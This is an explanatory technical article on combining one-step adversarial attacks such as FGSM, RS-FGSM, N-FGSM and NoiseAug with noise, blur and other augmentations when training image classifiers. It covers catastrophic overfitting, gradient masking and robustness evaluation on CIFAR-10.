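# Combining One-Step Adversarial Perturbations with Noise, Blur and Other Augmentations in Training

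## Adversarial training, data augmentation and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. At each step of training, an algorithm slightly changes the inputs in ways that raise the network's error, and the network learns to classify the changed inputs correctly. Data augmentation also changes the training inputs, by cropping, flipping or blurring images or adding random noise, but it doesn't target the network's weaknesses. Researchers often use the two together. The combination matters most for the kind of adversarial training that needs the least computation, which computes each change in a single step and often produces a network with no real robustness when used alone.

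Most experiments on the subject use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by shifting each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

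"Slightly" is usually defined by the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any colour value in the image. Colour values in a digital image typically run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels. Formally, the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. This limit is a convention for comparing methods, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) adopt it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* while remarking that robustness of this sort is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

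Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With network weights θ, an image x, its correct label y and a loss L that grows as the network's answer gets worse, the aim is

min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss for each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that loss small. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking a batch of images and then updating the weights on the attacked batch as if it were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still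 saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

### The fast gradient sign method

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so every practical method approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near x with a straight-line approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Then

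L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Only the products gᵢδᵢ depend on the perturbation. The budget limits each pixel separately, so a large change at one pixel uses up nothing that another pixel could have had, and each product can be maximised on its own. The best choice is δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. In short,

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as a pixel with a huge one, which looks odd until one remembers that the limit is per pixel. (A limit on the total Euclidean length of δ would make the best perturbation proportional to the gradient instead.)

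The same algebra shows why invisible changes can raise the loss so much. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ, or εmn if there are n of them with average absolute value m. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting three colours per pixel, so even if changing each value raises the loss only slightly, the total rise can be large.

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on FGSM digits with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a deep network, the quality of the attack depends on local linearity, meaning how close the loss is to linear within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are so close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this,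 reporting significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still fool an undefended network in that case, but the linear approximation it relies on is less accurate in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for curvature in the loss by taking many small steps. It starts at the clean image or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel a short distance α along the gradient's sign. It then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point, so the path can change direction as the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 to train their CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255.

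They also checked how good the resulting maxima were by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss, but acknowledged that rare, isolated ones might exist.

PGD training takes much more computation than one-step FGSM training, which is why people use FGSM despite its problems. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) counts one epoch (one pass over the training data) of FGSM training as equivalent to two ordinary epochs. By the same count, an epoch of 7-step PGD is equivalent to eight, or four times as much computation as FGSM. The paper's timings on CIFAR-10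 agree, at about 105 seconds per epoch for PGD and 25 for FGSM. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports 6,954 seconds for a full PGD training run and 1,996 for FGSM.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

Ordinary data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images that keep their meaning. Random cropping shifts the image, and a horizontal flip mirrors it. Noise augmentation adds a random number to each pixel, while blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. Cutout masks a randomly placed section of the image. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.

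Crops and flips are so common that even "plain" adversarial training normally includes them. Mądry and colleagues used both, and Pan and Yao applied them to every method they compared. The open question is therefore what the other augmentations add to crops and flips.

Noise and FGSM can both change every pixel by up to ε, but FGSM changes the loss far more. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For zero-mean noise, the expected value of g·δ is zero, and the pixel changes that raise the loss mostly cancel those that lower it. If all n entries of g have the same magnitude m and the noise at each entry is randomly +ε or −ε, the loss typically changes by about εm√n, compared with εmn for FGSM. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so FGSM's effect is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

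Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on noise could replace training on attacks. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, and counted errors on FGSM examples:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 89.4% |
| Random ±ε at each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 17.9% |

Noise alone had almost no effect. If it helps one-step adversarial training, it probably does so in some way other than by substituting for the attack. The 17.9% figure also needs careful interpretation, because training and testing used the same attack, FGSM, and success against it is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

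### Measuring robustness

Two numbers describe a robust classifier, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified test images and is usually lower for robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points below the same architectures with normal training. Robust accuracy is measured on test images after an attack within a set budget, and the figure means very little unless both the attack and the budget are named. Mądry and colleagues report that one of their CIFAR-10 networks had 87.3% clean accuracy, but 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

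Only the attack differed. An attack that fails on an image has not shown that the image is safe, since a better search might succeed, so every such score is an upper limit on the true robustness. Hence the preference for heavy attacks in testing, even for networks that trained on light ones. A common choice is PGD-50-10: 50 steps, repeated from 10 random starting points, with an image counted as robust only if all ten attempts fail. Wong and colleagues ran it with steps of 2/255. (A single number, as in PGD-10, gives the steps alone.)

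Running PGD for more steps does not fix all of its weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss it normally maximises. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic and gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any classification.

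Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves no settings for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which rescaling the outputs does not affect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

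AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy had 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but 40.2% under all four attacks.

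That model is an example of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients no longer lead an attack to its errors, even though the errors are still there. Gradient masking was once very common among proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on a form of it.

One-step adversarial training can unintentionally produce gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so curved near the data that one gradient step no longer finds a damaging perturbation. They found the second outcome in a large image classifier trained on one-step attacks. A one-step attack computed from the network's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of test images, while the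 same attack transferred from a different network caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker with full access to the network should do better than one without it, so this reversal indicates gradient masking.

AutoAttack is now the standard test, though not a conclusive one. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses it, also invites results from attacks designed against a particular defence. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a large network and synthetic training images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as first on the leaderboard. One-step methods on small networks score far lower, mostly between 37% and 50% in Pan and Yao's tests.

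### Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting

Wong and colleagues gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a failure in which a model's robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly falls to near zero while the model still resists the one-step attack used in training. Their plain FGSM training ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Starting the step from a random point within the perturbation budget (RS-FGSM) avoided the collapse in their main experiments. A later variant, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise.

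Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained the plain FGSM method and found that accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. A weak test would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% afterwards. This is gradient masking again, so a claim to have prevented catastrophic overfitting is only as reliable as the attack used to test it.

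In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test data gradually declines late in training while it keeps rising on the training data. A weak training attack is not the cause. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, observed it in ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

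A PGD attack on a few training images immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out data because it does not show up on training images. A single method can suffer from both. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step to 7/255, they avoided catastrophic overfitting, but robust test accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% over a long training run.

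Early stopping works better against the slow decline in robust accuracy during PGD training than against the sudden collapse during FGSM training. Rice and colleagues found that keeping the best checkpoint from a PGD run matched the gains of most newer algorithms. For plain FGSM training, Wong and colleagues got 38.86% robust accuracy by stopping at the collapse, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because the network had not finished training. An augmentation that raises the final robust accuracy of a one-step method might be preventing the collapse or slowing the later decline, and the final accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

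## One-step attacks and the ways to combine them with augmentation

Most one-step attacks are versions of a single formula, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) set out in *Make Some Noise*:

δ = ψ( η + α · sign ∇L(x + η, y) )

The attack adds noise η to the image x, computes the gradient of the loss at the noisy image, and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The function ψ either clips the total change so that no pixel is more than ε from its clean value, or leaves it as it is. The network then trains on x + δ, where δ is the resulting change, with the original label y. Versions of the attack differ only in the noise, the step size and the clipping. Each needs one gradient for the attack and one for the weight update, so they all take about the same compute.

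### FGSM, mixed losses and label leaking

Plain FGSM has no noise, a step of ε and nothing to clip. When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it, they did not train on attacked images alone. They minimised a weighted average of the clean loss and the adversarial loss,

a · L(x, y) + (1 − a) · L(x + δ, y)

with a = 0.5 in all their experiments. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits as well as robustness, and Goodfellow and colleagues saw test error on clean MNIST digits fall from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network with a different stopping rule brought it down to 0.78%.

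The clean half of the loss also protects clean accuracy. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports better results from a mixture of clean and adversarial examples than from adversarial examples alone, though it used PGD as the attack. Three later one-step methods described below, RS-FGSM (2020), N-FGSM (2022) and NoiseAug (2022), drop the clean term and update the weights only on attacked images.

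Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step training to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. A stranger problem was that FGSM attacks made images easier to classify for a network trained on FGSM examples. The network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had attacked with a budget of 8/255.

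They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the pattern of pluses and minuses it adds depends on that label. Because one gradient step is a simple and predictable transformation, a network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

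The remedy is to keep the true label out of the attack. The attack can instead use the class the network predicts, or step towards the least-likely class, to which the network gives the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues preferred the least-likely class for training. When they used it in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones, so the attack lowered accuracy again. Training with the predicted class worked badly, giving 40.9% accuracy on ordinary FGSM images at 8/255, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training and 76.2% after training with the least-likely class.

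Removing the leak did not make the networks robust to stronger attacks. The network trained with the least-likely class scored 3.0% against a multi-step version of the same attack at 8/255. Label leaking is therefore a separate problem from gradient masking. With label leaking, the perturbation reveals the correct label to the network, whereas with gradient masking, the attack fails to find a damaging perturbation. Either can inflate accuracy on FGSM examples.

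RS-FGSM, N-FGSM and NoiseAug all went back to using the true label. This is less of a concern for their published scores because multi-step attacks are now standard in testing, and Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappears under them. Pan and Yao describe a recent one-step method, LIET, that removes label information during training, this time to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

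### Random starts: R+FGSM and RS-FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues were the first to add noise to the formula. Their attack, R+FGSM, takes a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, to escape the sharp curvature that one-step training can create nearby. In the notation above, each pixel's noise is either +(ε − α) or −(ε − α), chosen at random, and the gradient step is α. The original paper uses α for the random step instead. The two steps add up to at most ε, so clipping is unnecessary.

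R+FGSM was mainly a way to expose weak defences. When Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step before the gradient step, the error rate of their adversarially trained ImageNet classifier rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without noise raised it only to 58.3%, so for this network a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the clean image.

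R+FGSM worked poorly as a training method. A network trained on it for 100 epochs on MNIST scored over 90% against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a different defence, which trains partly on perturbations computed from other, fixed networks, so the network in training can't weaken them by distorting its own gradients.

Wong and colleagues returned to random starts three years later. They had noticed that "free" adversarial training, a low-compute method that reuses each batch several times, was robust to PGD even though its individual steps looked like FGSM. Free training starts each attack from the previous perturbation rather than from zero, and they suspected that any non-zero start would be enough. Their version, RS-FGSM, draws each pixel's noise uniformly between −ε and +ε, takes a gradient step of 1.25ε, and clips the result to within ε of the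 clean image.

With a budget of 8/255, the noise ranges from −8 to +8 levels and the step is 10 levels. If the gradient sign is positive, a pixel with noise of −8 ends up 2 levels above its clean value, and any pixel with noise above −2 reaches the limit of +8. Pixels therefore end up between 2 and 8 levels from their clean values. R+FGSM with an even split of the budget can change a pixel only by −8, 0 or +8. Wong and colleagues thought this explained why R+FGSM failed, since the network might become robust at those three values but not between them.

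To find out which change mattered, Wong and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with both kinds of noise and two step sizes, using a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds for each combination:

| Noise at each pixel | Gradient step | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| +ε/2 or −ε/2 (R+FGSM) | ε/2 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| +ε/2 or −ε/2 | ε | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform between −ε and +ε | ε/2 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
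| Uniform between −ε and +ε | ε | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

Most of the improvement came from uniform noise, and a larger step helped only when combined with the noise. R+FGSM results varied so much between seeds that a single run could have made the method look either good or useless.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with FGSM from a uniform random start with a step of ε gave 44.01% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37%, which supports the idea that the start need not be random. Raising the step to 10/255 gave 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 gave 0.00%. A step that large pushes every pixel to the edge of the budget regardless of its starting noise, so the random start affects the final perturbation only by changing where the attack computes the gradient.

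### The six-minute result and what became of it

The paper became known for its fast training. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 in just over six minutes, using 15 epochs on a single graphics card. The original PGD training code took about 83 hours on the same hardware. On ImageNet, they reached 43% at the smaller budget of 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for "free" training.

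Most of the speedup on CIFAR-10 came from changes other than the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues also used half-precision arithmetic, a different network from the original, and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in about 17.5 minutes, so the attack itself made training less than three times faster. PGD training reached 50.69% in 40 epochs, which RS-FGSM did not match.

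The robustness was real, though. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues calculated, without relying on an attack, the exact share of test images that no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify. At a budget of 0.1, the share was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training.

RS-FGSM was also fragile. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) ran it with 25 random seeds on a conventional 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. The paper also examined a 30-epoch run that seemed to have succeeded, measuring accuracy every ten batches instead of once per epoch. That run had collapsed too, but had recovered within a few batches.

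Li and colleagues next trained with plain FGSM, without a random start, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped suddenly. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. Collapses were much rarer when they restored the random start. On this evidence, a random start reduces the risk of collapse and may help the network recover, but it cannot be relied on to do either over a long training run.

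*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that the random step in FGSM training helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller, and that randomness is not important in itself. The paper proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a nearby noisy copy point in different directions. This made FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets, but training took about three times as long.

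### Noise as augmentation: N-FGSM and NoiseAug

In 2022, two groups published nearly the same solution, which needs less computation. Both treated the noise as a change to the training image, like a crop or a flip, and no longer as part of the attack.

De Jorge and colleagues base their argument on how augmentation normally works in adversarial training. The attack starts from the augmented image, so the perturbation should be centred on that image and not on the original. For example, nobody would clip an attacked, mirrored photograph back to within 8/255 of the unmirrored one. If noise is augmentation too, there is no reason to clip the attacked image back towards the clean one or to keep the noise smaller than ε.

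Their method, N-FGSM, has two settings, the noise range k and the step size α. The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a random number between −k and k for every colour value and adds it to the image.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the noisy image, using the correct label.
3. It adds α times the sign of that gradient to the noisy image.
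4. It updates the network's weights on the result, without clipping it towards the clean image.

At a budget of 8/255, the noise in N-FGSM can change a pixel by up to 16 levels and the attack adds another 8, so a training image can differ from the clean one by up to 24 levels at any pixel. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, on average half of the pixels are outside the budget. Test attacks are still limited to 8/255 around the clean image, so N-FGSM trains on larger changes than it is tested against.

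NoiseAug came from an attempt to simplify GradAlign. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Noise Augmentation Is All You Need For FGSM Fast Adversarial Training*, first replaced the comparison of gradients with a comparison of outputs. They attacked an image and a noisy copy of it separately, then penalised the network for giving different outputs on the two. This worked slightly better than GradAlign in about half the training time. They then dropped the comparison and trained on a weighted average of the two ordinary losses,

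(1 − λ) · L(x + δ₁, y) + λ · L(x + η + δ₂, y)

where δ₁ is the perturbation for the clean image and δ₂ the one for the noisy copy. Larger values of λ made collapse less of a problem, and with λ = 1 the method did about as well as the version that compared outputs. At that setting, the first term vanishes and only the attacked noisy image remains.

The noise can be uniform or Gaussian, and the user chooses its scale. In the revised version of *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the noise as part of the perturbation in RS-FGSM, which uses a random start, and as part of the image in NoiseAug.

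Given the same noise, NoiseAug trains on the same images as N-FGSM with α = ε, although its clipping step can make it look closer to RS-FGSM. NoiseAug starts the perturbation at zero, takes a gradient step of 1.25ε and clips that step to ε, measured from the noisy image. The clipping therefore shortens only the step and leaves the noise η unchanged, which gives a total perturbation of η + ε · sign ∇L(x + η, y). Both groups report robust accuracy at least as high as GradAlign's in most of their one-step comparisons, without GradAlign's extra computation.

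The methods compare as follows, with R+FGSM shown for an even split of the budget:

| Method | Noise η | Gradient step | Clipping | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (2014) | none | ε | none | ε |
| R+FGSM (2017) | +ε/2 or −ε/2 | ε/2 | not needed | ε |
| RS-FGSM (2020) | uniform, up to ε | 1.25ε | around the clean image | ε |
| N-FGSM (2022) | uniform, up to 2ε | ε | none | 3ε |
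| NoiseAug (2022) | uniform or Gaussian, any scale | 1.25ε, cut to ε | around the noisy image | the noise plus ε |

Pan and Yao describe N-FGSM, like RS-FGSM, as a method of random initialisation rather than augmentation. They also cover newer methods that choose the starting point deliberately, for example from gradients saved earlier in training or from a universal perturbation (one that fools the network on many different images).

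### What clipping does to a single pixel

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, the budget and gradient step are both 8, the gradient sign is positive, and the noise is +12 or −12, which is stronger than the budget. Clipping around the clean image keeps the pixel between 92 and 108.

| Noise | Clipping | Noise only | Noise and attack | Contribution of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | around the clean value | 108 | 108 | 0 |
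| −12 | around the clean value | 92 | 96 | 4 |
| +12 | none | 112 | 120 | 8 |
| −12 | none | 88 | 96 | 8 |

With noise of +12, the pixel goes to 112, which clipping lowers to 108. The attack would take it from 112 to 120, which clipping also lowers to 108, so the attack adds nothing. With noise of −12, the pixel goes to 88, which clipping raises to 92. The attack would take it from 88 to 96, which is within the limits, so the attack adds 4 levels, half of its step. Without clipping, the attack adds its full 8 levels in both cases.

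The same calculation can be averaged over all possible noise values. If the noise is uniform between −16 and +16 and independent of the gradient sign, clipping removes half of the attack on average, and a quarter of the pixels lose it entirely. If the noise is limited to the budget, between −8 and +8, three quarters of an 8-level step remains on average. With clipping around the clean image, stronger noise therefore removes more of the attack and makes the training image more like one with noise alone, which is the trade-off that de Jorge and colleagues identified in RS-FGSM.

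Comparing the final perturbation on whole images with and without the gradient step showed that clipping reduced the attack's contribution. As the noise grew stronger, robust accuracy with clipping fell further below robust accuracy without it.

### Four ways to combine an attack with an augmentation

Unlike blurring, masking and mixing, noise has the same form as an attack, a number added to each pixel. Combining an attack with any of these four augmentations requires choosing where to compute the attack's gradient. Let T(x) be the augmented version of an image x.

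| Combination | Where the attack computes the gradient | What the network trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Augment, then attack | at the augmented image T(x) | T(x) + δ |
| Attack, then augment | at the original image x | T(x + δ) |
| Separate portions | at x, for the attacked portion only | x + δ for some images, T(x) for others |
| Gradient-chosen augmentation | at T(x), with respect to the settings of T | T(x) with the chosen settings |

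The augmentation usually comes before the attack, as in N-FGSM and NoiseAug. The attack is then computed on the image that the network will train on, and no later augmentation weakens the perturbation. With Cutout, the attack also perturbs the masked square. With Mixup, the loss includes both labels, so the attack works against both in proportion to their weights. RS-FGSM also computes its gradient at the noisy image, but it then clips around the clean image, so it doesn't fit this scheme neatly.

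An augmentation applied after the attack can undo part of it. Suppose FGSM changes neighbouring pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8 and so on. A blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours shrinks these changes to a third of their size and reverses their signs. If the blur comes before the attack, the full 8 levels remain. Cutout after the attack deletes the perturbation inside the masked square, and an equal Mixup of two attacked images cancels the perturbations wherever their signs differ. Adding noise after the attack gives a total change of the same form as N-FGSM, x + η + δ, but the attack has already computed its gradient at the clean image, so the noise can't help it if the loss is sharply curved there.

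Masking after the attack can still be useful. One of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with FGSM had a first layer that randomly set a fifth of the input values to zero during training, which also removed the perturbation from those values. After training, this network misclassified 11.6% of FGSM examples and 11.1% of R+FGSM examples, so it showed little sign of a distorted gradient. Without the masking layer, the same network misclassified only 4.3% of FGSM examples but 40.6% of R+FGSM examples. However, masking helped only marginally in their other three architectures, and it slowed training considerably.

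The separate-portions approach never augments and attacks the same image. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave each attacked image a weight of 0.3 in the loss, so the attacked half contributed about 23% of the total weight. Replacing the unattacked half with blurred or noisy images gives a mixed training set. This takes less computation than attacking every image, about 1.5 ordinary epochs per epoch instead of 2, because only half of the images need an attack gradient. But the network is never trained on images that are both augmented and attacked, and the augmentation can affect the attack only indirectly, through the weights that the network learns. Experiments on mixed training sets can test whether this indirect effect is enough.

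Gradient-chosen augmentation replaces random settings with harmful ones. A blur, for instance, has a width s. The chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes with that width,

dL/ds = g · (∂T/∂s)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the blurred image, and ∂T/∂s is the rate at which each of those pixels changes as the blur widens. A one-step attack then moves s up or down according to the sign of this single number. It has far less freedom than FGSM, which makes a separate choice for every colour value in the image. Its limit also works differently, because it applies to the blur width and not to the pixels. A modest blur across a sharp edge can change some pixels by much more than 8 levels, so robustness to the worst blur and robustness within a pixel budget are different properties. Researchers have tried this approach with blur, where the gradient chooses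 the blur itself.

FGSM can be seen as a case of the same idea. If the augmentation is noise, its settings are the individual noise values, and using the gradient to choose them within ±ε gives the FGSM perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly described adversarial training as a search for the hardest examples among the noisy versions of an image.

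## Controlled experiments on adding noise before the attack

To isolate the effect of noise, an experiment must vary the noise while keeping the network, images, training schedule and test attack the same. Researchers ran the main experiments on noise between 2017 and 2022, mostly on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. The two most detailed studies are de Jorge and colleagues' work on N-FGSM and Zhang and colleagues' work on NoiseAug. Both groups trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, for 30 epochs and measured robust accuracy with PGD-50-10, normally at the perturbation budget used in training. De Jorge and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 results over three random seeds.

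### Noise without an attack

If noise alone made networks robust, training would not require computing an attack. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten copies of every image, each with Gaussian noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 (about 13/255) for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that FGSM training usually strengthens a network in only one direction around each image, while random noise covers many directions.

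Some of their results strongly favoured noise. They computed attacks on a separate, undefended network and transferred them to the defended ones. Against FGSM with a random first step on MNIST, accuracy was 80.25% after noise training, 49.77% after FGSM training and 40.70% with no defence. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from 51.55% to 59.96%, but lowered it slightly under three more elaborate attacks. For example, accuracy fell from 77.79% to 76.61% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to look for a small perturbation.

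Transferred attacks are usually weaker than attacks computed directly on the defended network. For direct attacks, Zantedeschi and colleagues used only versions of FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues later trained networks on uniform noise alone and tested them with PGD-50-10. The noise gave some robustness at small perturbation budgets, but became much less effective as the budget rose towards 8/255.

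Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, reported far better results on ImageNet for a defence that trains without an attack. They fine-tuned a pretrained ImageNet classifier on a mixture of ordinary images and images compressed with a modified JPEG algorithm and covered in Gaussian noise. After 28 epochs of fine-tuning for a budget of 4/255, it had 63.01% clean accuracy and 30.85% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts. RS-FGSM training gave 55.45% and 30.18%. Taken at face value, noise and compression matched the one-step attack's accuracy under PGD and kept 7.6 points more clean accuracy.

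The attack may have been too weak, though. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD fails if the classifier compresses its test images, as this defence normally does. An attacker can instead compute gradients through a smooth approximation of the compression. Zhang and Gao ran an attack of this kind in a separate test, on an ensemble of five networks for different compression levels, and accuracy fell only from 78% to 60%. They attributed the small drop to the difficulty of approximating five transformations at once. But that difficulty could be gradient masking, in which case a better attack might have found many more errors.

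### Noise strength and step size

De Jorge and colleagues varied N-FGSM's noise range k and step size α at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Noise range k | Step of 6/255 | Step of 8/255 | Step of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.14% (85.52%) | 47.93% (81.54%) | 0.00% (82.81%) |
| 8/255 | 44.44% (85.03%) | 48.16% (81.57%) | 49.68% (77.32%) |
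| 16/255 | 44.44% (84.49%) | 48.12% (80.58%) | 49.77% (76.49%) |

Where training succeeded, quadrupling the amount of noise changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The step size mattered much more. With enough noise, increasing it from 6/255 to 10/255 raised robust accuracy by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 8.

The noise range determined whether training collapsed. A range of 4/255 prevented collapse with a step of 8/255 but not with one of 10/255. A range of 8/255 was enough for a step of 10/255, but when de Jorge and colleagues raised the step to 12/255, robust accuracy fell to zero. Preventing collapse therefore seems to require a minimum noise range, which rises with the step size, and going far above that minimum brings little further benefit.

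Noise also makes the training perturbation larger, but increasing its size in other ways did not prevent collapse in two experiments. With N-FGSM's default settings, the squared length of the perturbation averages 7ε²/3 per colour value, with (2ε)²/3 = 4ε²/3 from the noise and ε² from the step. For FGSM it is ε². De Jorge and colleagues increased the step without adding noise, and robust accuracy stayed at zero. They also trained RS-FGSM with a budget of 12/255 and tested it at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was zero, compared with 46.08% after training at 8/255.

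### Clipping and random starts

At this budget, RS-FGSM without clipping is N-FGSM with k = 8/255 and α = 10/255. The results of de Jorge and colleagues therefore include a direct test of clipping. Removing it raised robust accuracy from 46.08% to 49.68% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.05% to 77.32%.

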